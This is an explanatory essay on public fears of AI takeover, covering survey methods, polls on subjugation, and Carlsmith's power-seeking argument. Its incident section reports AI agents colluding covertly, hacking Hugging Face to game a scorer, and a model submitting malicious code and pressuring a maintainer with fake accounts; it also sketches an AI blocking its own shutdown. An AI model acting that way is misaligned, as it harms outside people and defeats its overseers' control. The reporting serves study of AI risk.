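Studies define sociotechnical blindness differently. *Born to Fear the Machine?*, a study of genetic and environmental influences on attitudes to AI, describes it as fear of losing control over AI, including fear of malfunctions, misuse and machines that escape human oversight. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* describes it as concern that AI may distort relationships between humans and machines. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, another study of nursing students, defines it as an inability to understand how AI works internally. *Artificial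 Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, which pools the results of earlier studies, links it to a lack of knowledge about AI applications.

The meaning of "AI configuration" also varies by study. It can be unease about humanlike robots, anxiety about setting up and maintaining AI systems, or worry that those systems will fail.

The phrase "sociotechnical blindness" originally described a mistake rather than a fear. According to *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, Johnson and Verdicchio argued that people become anxious partly because they think about autonomous machines and overlook the humans who build and run them. The name implies that people who score high on the factor make this mistake, but their answers don't show that, because a person can know that humans run AI systems and still worry that those humans will lose control.

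#### How well the factors hold up

Psychologists use Cronbach's alpha to measure how consistently people answer a group of related statements. It is 1 when the answers agree perfectly. For the eight learning statements, *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* gives the original value as 0.974, but among the nursing students in the latent profile study it was only 0.473. With eight statements, those values correspond to average correlations between statements of roughly 0.82 and 0.10. The learning statements therefore barely measured a common fear among these students, perhaps because of the translation or the scoring.

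A very high alpha can also be a sign of redundancy, and an average correlation of 0.82 suggests that some of the statements here nearly repeat each other. One of them is "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious", and eight versions of much the same statement are bound to produce a factor.

This repetition affects the total when researchers add up the answers. Alsudays reviewed 30 studies of employees and found that general AI anxiety was by far the most studied, while specific fears such as job replacement received much less attention. Answers on the 21-statement scale range from 1 to 7, so totals range from 21 to 147. Someone who is terrified that AI will escape control, and who gives a 7 to all four statements on sociotechnical blindness and a 1 to everything else, scores 45. Someone who dreads only having to learn new software, and who gives eight 7s and a 1 to everything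 else, scores 69, which counts as much more AI anxiety.

Fears may also go together because some people worry more in general. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) grouped people instead of fears. They used nine questions about the risks of AI to divide 5,255 US adults into four classes, from "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) to "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%). The classes that were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious problems in their communities. Speeding has nothing to do with AI, so a general tendency to see danger may partly explain why AI fears go together.

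### Human qualities and the jobs that need them

In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked why people fear AI more in some jobs than in others. They argue that people compare the human qualities they think a job requires with the qualities they think AI could have. The more of the required qualities they think AI would lack, the more they fear it in that job.

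To test this, the researchers surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each profession should be. After a one-minute video about AI, they rated how far AI could have each quality "at its full potential". Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each job.

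For each person and job, the researchers counted the qualities on which AI scored at least as high as the job required, giving a number from 0 to 8. For example, suppose someone thinks a judge should be 90 for fairness and 85 for competence, and that AI could reach 70 for fairness and 90 for competence. Competence counts as a match, but fairness does not.

The prediction held for individuals, but the link was very weak. Each extra match went with a fall in fear of about one point out of 100, and the number of matches explained only 0.4% of the variation in fear. When the researchers averaged the answers for each job in each country, the number of matches explained 40% of the variation in those averages.

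Averaging can do this because individual quirks cancel out. One person may rate everything at 90 and another at 30, but the average of 500 people is steady. The stronger result therefore helps predict a country's reaction to AI doctors but is little help in predicting a particular patient's. Part of the 40% also comes from differences between jobs that are unrelated to national culture. When the model gave each job its own baseline level of fear, the share explained by the matches fell to about 15%.

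People feared AI judges most or second most in all 20 countries, and considerably more than the checklist predicted. Dong and colleagues conclude that something outside the checklist also contributes to this fear. One possible factor is that people object to a machine having the power to send someone to prison, however fair and competent it is.

It is also unclear whether people imagined themselves as the worker being replaced or as someone the worker serves. A judge who expects to be dismissed and a defendant who expects a bad trial could both say they are very afraid of AI judges. The checklist suits the defendant better because it concerns how well AI would do the job, and an accountant may lose her job to a program that she thinks does it very well.

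### Clusters in the Russian data

HSE and ROMIR returned to the question of which fears the same people share, this time with the 28 scenarios in their 2025 survey. For every pair of scenarios, they calculated a *Jaccard coefficient*:

*J* = people who have both fears / people who have at least one of them

*J* is 0 if nobody has both fears and 1 if everyone who has either fear has both. Suppose that, in a group of 100, 40 people fear that AI will replace teachers, 40 fear that it will replace doctors, and 30 of them fear both. Then 40 + 40 − 30 = 50 people have at least one of the fears, and *J* is 30/50, or 0.6. The 50 people with neither fear don't affect *J*.

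From the pairs with strong links, the researchers drew three clusters. Average concern is similar in all three, between 42.5% and 47.4%.

| Cluster | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Personal control and manipulation | illegal collection of personal data, surveillance, social rating |
| Harm to society | inequality, loss of moral values, harm to children, loss of trust in information, malicious use of technology |
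| Harm to the labour market | disappearing professions, replacement of teachers, replacement of doctors, harm to pupils' development, loss of critical thinking, people becoming like robots |

The diagram also shows data theft, bank fraud and cyberattacks, but the average published for the control cluster only works out without them.

The name of the labour cluster is misleading, because half of its scenarios are about effects on people's minds and characters rather than work. Elsewhere in the same report, HSE and ROMIR describe the cluster more accurately as harm to "human potential", including in the labour market.

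The clusters exactly match the three subject areas into which HSE and ROMIR had divided their 28 scenarios. Every scenario in the labour cluster comes from the AI list, every one in the society cluster from the information technology list, and every one in the control cluster from the information security list.

The clusters separate some scenarios that are almost the same. The society cluster includes a scenario in which people lose human qualities such as kindness and mutual help, while the labour cluster includes one in which AI makes people like robots by taking away their kindness and mutual help. If respondents answered the questions list by list, the clusters may partly reflect the questionnaire's layout, since people tend to answer neighbouring questions alike. Respondents may also have reacted to the words "artificial intelligence" themselves.

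#### Why subjugation is missing

Eleven of the 28 scenarios don't appear in any cluster. They include the subjugation of humanity, AI escaping its creators' control, the pace of change, and the replacement of respondents or their relatives at work. HSE and ROMIR explain that some scenarios had weak links to the others.

The Jaccard coefficient tends to be lower for uncommon fears, so it may make fear of subjugation look more separate from other fears than it is. Three invented pairs show this effect. Each row again describes 100 people.

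| Pair | Have each fear | Would have both by chance | Have both | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement of teachers, replacement of doctors | 40 | 16 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Bank fraud, data theft | 60 | 36 | 36 | 0.43 |
| Subjugation, loss of control | 30 | 9 | 16 | 0.36 |

In this example, fear of bank fraud and fear of data theft are unrelated and overlap only because both are so common. Fear of subjugation and fear of losing control overlap nearly twice as often as they would by chance, but their coefficient is lower. A researcher who kept only links above 0.4 would therefore keep the unrelated pair and drop the related one.

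HSE and ROMIR published neither the coefficients nor their cut-off, so nobody outside the project can check whether this happened. The seven scenarios that worried the fewest people, including subjugation, are all missing, which suggests that it did. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the decline in face-to-face contact was among the most common worries and is missing too. But subjugation's absence from the groups is not evidence that people who fear it have no other fears in common.

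### Sorting by hand

A year earlier, HSE and ROMIR had grouped the scenarios by judgment alone. Their 2024 report put the replacement of teachers, the disappearance of professions and the fear of failing to master some new technology under "negative effects of technology on people", and put a robot revolution in a separate list about AI. This grouping has a place for every fear, but only because the first category covers nearly any harm technology can do.

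In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) also sorted fears by hand, but to find out whether the people who shape AI have the same fears as everyone else. For the people who shape AI, they used the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. Three of the researchers read the magazine's interviews, marked passages about how AI might be used and what it might do, and together sorted them into hopes and fears. For everyone else, the team collected the views of 330 Americans through an interactive website.

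The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential figures emphasised regulation. The public's fear is compatible with the surveys in which a machine takeover came near the bottom, because getting out of control covers much more than a takeover. It includes, for example, a trading program that keeps selling shares after its operators try to stop it.

The two groups also differ less than they seem to, since a person who calls for regulation as a remedy may well be worried about the same loss of control that the public fears. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential figures talk about regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money out of AI. That may be true of some of them, but magazine interviews can't establish it.

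The same goes for any grouping that experts make by reading what others have said. Even a sensible, easy-to-use grouping doesn't show that the people who expressed the fears would have divided them that way.

### Where four fears end up

The table places four fears in each scheme. Some placements are judgment calls, particularly where no category clearly fits.

| Scheme | Subjugation | Job loss | Pace of change | Replacement of teachers |
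|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes and fears | uprising | obsolescence | no place | obsolescence or alienation |
| Eight anxiety factors | existential risk | job replacement | learning, in part | job replacement, in part |
| Four anxiety factors | sociotechnical blindness, in part | job replacement | learning, in part | job replacement, in part |
| Checklist of qualities | no place | no clear place | no place | would fit, but untested |
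| Russian clusters, 2025 | missing | labour market (other people's professions only) | missing | labour market |
| Russian hand-made groups, 2024 | AI | effects on people | effects on people | effects on people |

Job loss is the easiest fear to place, but the 2025 clusters include the disappearance of other people's professions and leave out the loss of one's own job, which suggests that these are two fears. Wang and Wang's scale doesn't separate them clearly, because one of its statements is about AI replacing "someone's job", and a person with a secure job can agree with that out of sympathy.

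Only the scheme drawn from stories has a category that clearly fits subjugation. "Existential risk" is close, but it also covers human extinction, whereas a subjugated humanity would still be alive. Subjugation may also fit under sociotechnical blindness, depending on which study's definition of that factor is used.

The schemes differ most on the replacement of teachers. A teacher may fear losing a salary, which is obsolescence. A pupil may fear spending the school day with a screen, which is closer to alienation. Parents may doubt that software can be warm or patient enough for a seven-year-old. The checklist describes this kind of worry, although Dong and colleagues didn't ask about teachers. The Russian clusters group the replacement of teachers with both disappearing professions and harm to pupils, so the data don't show which of these fears people mainly have in mind. The difference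 matters because a retraining programme might reassure the teacher but wouldn't address the parents' doubts.

Fear about the pace of change fits none of the schemes well. Anxiety about learning comes closest. It matched the 2024 version of the Russian scenario, in which *you* would one day fail to master some new technology, but in the 2025 version *most people* won't have time to keep up. Someone who learns new software easily can still believe that and worry about it on behalf of their parents or their country.

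This fear probably fits poorly because it is about how quickly AI might do something, while the other three are about what it might do. If a town loses its call centre jobs over twenty years, many of the staff retire and their children train for something else. If it loses the same jobs in one year, hardly anyone has had time to prepare.

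## What people mean by AI subjugating humanity, and how many fear it

AI subjugating humanity means AI systems holding lasting power over living people, with nobody able to overrule them. Pollsters seldom ask about this. In September 2026, they asked Americans whether AI might threaten human survival, destroy humanity or harm people on its own, and each time most were worried or saw a real risk. In Russia, only about 30% were concerned when asked about AI subduing humanity. Much of the gap between that figure and the highest American one, 73%, may come from differences in question wording and answer options.

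### Subjugation and its near relatives

Subjugation is a different outcome from extinction, which would leave nobody to rule. Either could happen without the other. Terrorists could use AI to design a virus that wipes out humanity without any machine holding power, and machines could rule a healthy population for centuries.

*Loss of control* can be a much smaller event. Suppose a company's AI agent keeps deleting files for six hours after being ordered to stop, until an engineer cuts the power to its server. The company lost control of the agent, but the agent never had power over society.

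People could also lose influence gradually, without any AI disobeying them. Banks might let AI decide who gets a loan, ministries might let it draft their budgets, and armies might let it plan their campaigns, each because it does the work better or more cheaply. Thirty years later, few officials would understand the decisions they sign. Researchers call this process *gradual disempowerment*. It leads to subjugation only if people can no longer take back control of those decisions.

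Finally, some people could use AI to rule others. That is misuse, however oppressive it becomes, because humans still give the orders.

| Scenario | Are people alive? | Can any human overrule the AI? | Who holds power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjugation | yes | no | AI systems |
| Extinction | no | nobody is left to try | AI systems or nobody |
| Loss of control of one system | yes | not promptly, but usually later | people |
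| Gradual loss of influence | yes | yes, with growing difficulty | people, then increasingly AI systems |
| Rule through AI | yes | yes, the rulers can | a few people |

### Three hard cases

An AI that ran the hospitals, courts and economy so well that nobody was poor would still have subjugated humanity if it politely refused every attempt to replace it. The definition depends on who has the last word, not on how well people live, just as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Many people might gladly accept such a ruler, and perhaps they would be right to, but that is an argument that subjugation can be worth having, not that it hasn't happened. Their consent doesn't change the classification either, because what matters is whether they can withdraw it and overrule the AI. If they can't, their grandchildren will live under a ruler they never chose.

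It is harder to say whether a society is subjugated if it could switch off its AI systems but would then starve. Modern cities would soon run short of food without electricity, but the power grid doesn't rule anyone because it doesn't decide how people should live. Dependence becomes subjugation when AI systems make such decisions and people can't change one decision without shutting down everything.

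For example, suppose an AI that manages all farming bans meat. If parliament can order it to lift the ban, the society is merely dependent on it. If the only way to lift the ban is to turn the system off and lose the harvest, the off switch is nearly useless because the consequences of using it are too severe. Those consequences could range from a week of disruption to a famine, so there is no sharp line between dependence and subjugation.

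A dictator with an AI police force has not been overtaken by AI, even though the citizens can't overrule the machines that arrest them. One human still can. The difference means little to a prisoner, but it matters to anyone trying to end the regime, because opponents can bribe, frighten or overthrow a dictator, who will in any case die one day. (They do lose one traditional hope, which is that the police will refuse to fire on a crowd.)

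If the dictator dies, nobody else has the password, and the machines keep enforcing the dictator's last orders, then AI systems hold lasting power that no human can overrule. This meets the definition of subjugation even though no machine has rebelled or wanted anything, whereas most popular versions of the fear include a machine with a motive.

### Butler, Čapek and Turing

People feared being subjugated by machines before computers existed. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper. Butler argued that humans were breeding machines, that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would still depend on human help.

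Butler nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine. If people found that impossible, he added, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". The letter is at least half a joke and describes no uprising, but it already contains the ideas of a benevolent machine ruler and of machines that people depend on too much to switch off.

The classic story of a machine revolt is *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Published in 1920, it introduced the word *robot*, from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers all over the world. They obey until one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more like humans, and then they revolt. One robot says it wants to be master over people, but instead of ruling humanity, the robots kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

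Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, thought machines could take control without a revolt. In his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he argued that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, partly because they wouldn't die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants have destroyed their advanced machinery for fear that it would take over.

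In a BBC radio talk the same year, Turing also said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing's machines take control because they are more capable, not because they have a grievance, which makes his version closer to the one AI researchers argue about today.

### The slave revolt in the Russian survey

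In the scenario behind HSE and ROMIR's figure of about 30%, AI tires of being humanity's slave and decides to subdue it. The AI's grievance resembles the robots' in *R.U.R.*, but the outcome is closer to the one in Butler's letter.

This scenario comes closer to subjugation as defined than anything else in these surveys, but it covers only one route. To worry about it, a respondent has to imagine an AI that can get tired, resents its work and decides to act. Someone who thinks software can't be tired of anything can dismiss the scenario without considering whether AI might gain power in another way. Someone who worries about banks and ministries handing over their decisions has no reason to choose it either. The wording also mentions only AI's decision to subdue humanity, so a respondent might worry about the attempt while expecting it to fail.

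These features probably lower the figure, though a familiar story may also raise it by making the event easier to picture. Journalists do use such stories. www1.ru's *I'll be back* (2025) reported that nearly a third of Russians fear a rise of the machines, then described Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Skynet tries to exterminate people, so readers could easily mistake a figure about being ruled for one about being killed.

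Surveys can find similar percentages for quite different fears. According to Interfax's *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023), 33% of Russians surveyed by the Public Opinion Foundation said that the rapid spread of neural networks, the kind of software behind today's chatbots, had negative implications for humanity. They foresaw mental decline, unemployment, growing dependence on AI and life-threatening technical failures. None of these is an AI revolt, though dependence could be an early step towards humans gradually losing influence.

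### The American polls of September 2026

In September 2026, a month of unusually loud warnings about AI, several pollsters asked Americans about the worst it might do. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that an Anthropic researcher resigned that month and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the leading US developers to slow down together. This news may explain some of the alarm in the polls.

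#### Quinnipiac: concern about survival

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. In it, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026) gives the sample size as 1,202.

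Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used live interviewers to survey 1,316 adults by landline and mobile phone on 14–18 May, and published a margin of error of 3.4 points. If weighting reduced the September poll's precision by as much, its margin would be about 3.6 points, which is far too small to put the majority in doubt.

The wording is a bigger problem than the margin. "Could" and "potentially" each soften the claim, so respondents only had to be concerned about a possibility. The question is also about survival, so the answers are weak evidence of how many people fear subjugation. Someone who expects AI to rule humanity kindly forever could truthfully answer "not concerned at all", while someone who worries only about terrorists using AI to design a virus could answer "very concerned".

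The same poll, which found that most Americans are concerned about AI and human survival, also asked whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans using AI were the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion.

The share of people who worry about autonomous agents could be higher than 33%, because respondents who feared both agents and human misuse had to pick one. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm, but the question measured only which concern was greater, so the 52% who chose people may have been only slightly more worried about them than about agents.

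#### Politico: the judged risk of destruction

Politico's poll measured how likely people thought the danger was, rather than how worried they were about it. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September. Of those, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. According to Landymore, 22% saw a very small risk or none.

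The published margin of 2.2 points is what the simple formula gives for 2,064 people, so it seems not to account for any precision lost through weighting. Even a margin twice as wide would still leave a majority. More seriously, the answer "almost certain" is ambiguous. Some of the 17% who gave it may mean that AI *could* destroy humanity, as a large asteroid could, without thinking that it *will*.

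Headlines reported this judgment of risk as an emotion. Landymore's headline described most Americans as "terrified", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described them as afraid. Some surely are. But 48% of respondents in the poll wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity and still didn't choose a pause, which would be a strange answer from someone who was terrified.

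The word "risk" also explains most of the apparent conflict with the poll reported by Jain, in which 27% of voters called human extinction from AI likely. A passenger told that a plane had a 5% chance of crashing would call that an enormous risk but wouldn't call a crash likely.

#### CBS News: machines acting on their own

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is close to a fear of losing control of AI, and it covers harms ranging from one agent wrecking a hospital's records to a war between machines and humanity. The question does not include AI holding lasting power or people being unable to overrule it.

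In an earlier poll, on 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) asked adults what purposes AI companies and developers had in trying to encourage AI's use. Some 78% said one purpose was to "give themselves more power", which is relevant to the fear that people will rule through AI. The same share said one purpose was to replace human workers, and 68% said one was to make tasks easier. Some of the 78% may have meant market share or influence over politicians rather than technology companies governing the country. Still, suspicion of the people behind AI is at least as common as fear of AI itself.

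### Other questions about control

Other pollsters have used the word "control", though with different meanings. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The question measured political priorities rather than fear, and about as many respondents gave the same importance to protecting workers.

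Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 79% of voters think they control technology and 20% think technology controls them. The 20% are presumably thinking of how often they look at their phones, rather than of literal subjugation.

The figure 73% is easy to misread because it appeared in two polls within about a week. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Such harm could include mass unemployment or widespread fraud, neither of which would threaten human survival.

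| Survey | What people judged | Measure | Result | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE and ROMIR, 2025 | AI tires of being humanity's slave and decides to subdue it | concern | 29.9% | subjugation, by one route |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | future AI threatens human survival | concern | 73% | extinction |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | people using AI, or autonomous agents, harm humanity | greater concern | 52% and 33% | misuse and loss of control |
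| Politico, as told by Anadolu Agency | advanced AI destroys humanity | judged likelihood | 63% at least moderate | extinction |
| CBS News, September | AI models act on their own to harm people | concern | most | loss of control |
| Reuters/Ipsos, as told by Lange | AI companies do too little to prevent serious harm | concern | 73% | any serious harm |
| AP-NORC, as told by Ortutay and Sanders | the government keeps AI under human control | political priority | about 80% | loss of control or subjugation |

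None of the American questions in the table describes AI ruling living people who can't overrule it. Respondents may well have had that in mind when answering some questions, but the percentages can't show how many did.

### How 30% becomes 73%

The answer options could explain much of the gap between the Russian 30% and Quinnipiac's 73%. Quinnipiac offered four levels of concern with no middle option, unlike the Russian five-point scale, and its 73% includes people who were only "somewhat concerned".

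The 2024 wave of the Russian study, in which 44% of respondents took neither side on subjugation, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If they had had to take a side and had divided in the same proportions as the 29.6% who were worried and the 26.4% who weren't, the share who were worried would have been

29.6 / (29.6 + 26.4) ≈ 53%

That would close a little over half of the gap. If all of the 44% had chosen "somewhat concerned", the figure would have been 73.6%, almost exactly Quinnipiac's result. The match is a coincidence, and such a one-sided split is unlikely, but the calculation shows that the same opinions can produce either poll's headline figure.

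Counting the American answers more strictly also narrows the gap. Only 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were *very* concerned, and 37% of Politico's called the risk significant or almost certain. Both figures are within ten points of the Russian one.

Answer options can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's figure of 27% for rogue AI also includes people who were only somewhat worried. The format probably kept that figure down, since people reading a list of 20 harms can easily pass over the end of civilisation and focus on harms such as losing their job. Quinnipiac asked respondents specifically how concerned they were about survival. Anthropic's survey also came before the warnings of September 2026.

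Wording matters even when the format is similar. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. If moderates are in between, the national figure must be well below 73%. It makes sense that more people worry that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" than worry about it "causing the end of humanity", because people might still avert a threat. YouGov's usual online method may also matter, since people sometimes answer a live interviewer differently from a screen.

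The Russian and Quinnipiac surveys also sampled different kinds of people, took place more than a year apart and described different events. The effects of these differences can't be separated, so the figures can't show whether Americans fear an AI takeover more than Russians do.

A pollster could find out how much the wording matters by randomly splitting a sample in half and giving each half a different question with the same answer choices. One half would get the question about the tired slave. The other might be asked, "How concerned are you, if at all, that AI systems will gain lasting power over people, and that no person will be able to overrule them?" A second question could then ask how likely people think this is, with answers in percentages instead of words like "possible" and "almost certain."

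## The case that AI could take control, step by step

Researchers who fear an AI takeover mostly imagine a system with an aim that its makers got slightly wrong, which gathers power because power helps with almost any aim, rather than the tired slave in the Russian survey. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks, divided this story into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

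Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise its profits over the next ten years. More money, more computers and support from a few officials would all help. So would preventing anyone from switching the system off, since it can't raise profits once it is off. To take these steps, the system only has to plan well and have an objective that leaves out most of what its owners care about. It doesn't have to be conscious, hate its owners or feel overworked.

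The objection that software has no feelings therefore applies to the fear of a slave revolt but not to Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on AI resenting people. A chess program, for example, can take its opponent's queen without feeling any resentment.

### Six premises and their product

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they model with reasonable accuracy what gaining power would achieve. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

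| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
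| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for the fifth premise is therefore the chance that humanity loses power in a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, not the overall chance.

An *existential catastrophe* here means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Whether losing power would count as one is a question of values, so the chance that humanity loses power is the product of the first five premises alone, 5.4%. That figure covers both subjugation and extinction, since humanity would lose its power in either case.

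Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he entered the lowest and highest values he found plausible for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also notes that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which may bias his judgment.

The first two premises look much safer now than they did in 2021. A reader who grants both outright and keeps Carlsmith's original values for the rest gets

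0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or about 10%. Most of the disagreement today is about the other four numbers.

### Why multiplying many steps can understate a risk

Critics of this method warn of a "multiple-stage fallacy", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. One problem is that people seldom call anything nearly certain, so dividing an argument into more steps lowers its estimated probability even when nothing about the world has changed. Someone who gives every step a 90% chance will give the argument 90% if it has one step, 53% if they divide it into six, and 28% if they divide it into twelve.

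It is also hard to imagine already knowing that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, that would suggest people are bad at controlling them. The fifth premise should then seem more likely than it does today, but someone filling in the table may forget to adjust for this.

Finally, the same outcome can happen in another way, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

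Using fewer steps has its own risk, because it is easier to overlook how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the longer version and already knew its result. The premises are more useful for finding where two people disagree than for estimating a probability.

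### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI.

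OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning suggests that their main goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Some joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task.

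The investigation covered mainly one week, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says every important removal is noted in the report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read them. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, in which nobody was harmed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real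 software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study that replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. This suggests that the attacks were not all honest mistakes that clearer information could correct. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

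Such incidents seem rare, but the rate depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to do this, since only 9.2 million contained enough signs of internet access for a closer look. In AISI's exercise, where the model had the opportunity, Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five. Both the exercise and Anthropic's four cases were hacking tests with some normal safeguards switched off, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

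The two incidents are good evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their makers didn't intend and seek access and information along the way. They are also some evidence of how quickly people notice. They don't settle whether society will give such systems real authority, whether a serious attempt to take control could succeed, or whether that control would last.

### Will AI be good enough?

The Hugging Face agents planned a project lasting several days and divided it among hundreds of participants. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the group reached milestones that no participant could have reached alone. There are also signs that AI systems can work out their own situation. When AISI put an agent in a closed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

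The evidence is strong for some tasks that bring power. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are among the things that alarmed the board member, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend.

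But AI systems are unusually easy to train in mathematics and hacking because a computer can check their answers. It is much harder to check whether a speech will win over a parliament or a campaign plan will win a war. Nobody has yet seen an AI system outmanoeuvre experienced politicians or generals in a real contest.

A deeper objection is that intelligence and power are different things. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people owe their power to technology and organisation more than to their brains. If they are right, an AI system acting alone should be compared with people who have AI tools, laws, police and control of the electricity. This objection does not challenge Carlsmith's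 first premise, which concerns only what people can build, but it weakens the inference that a capable system would be powerful.

### Will people deploy it widely?

Companies already sell AI agents, and AISI says people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision. According to AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, leading AI companies also use models internally for research and development, including research on AI safety. The investigations of the 2026 incidents also relied on AI. METR needed AI agents to read the transcripts, and Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million it had flagged. Both had good reasons to distrust AI systems, but they used them because no team of people could have read that much.

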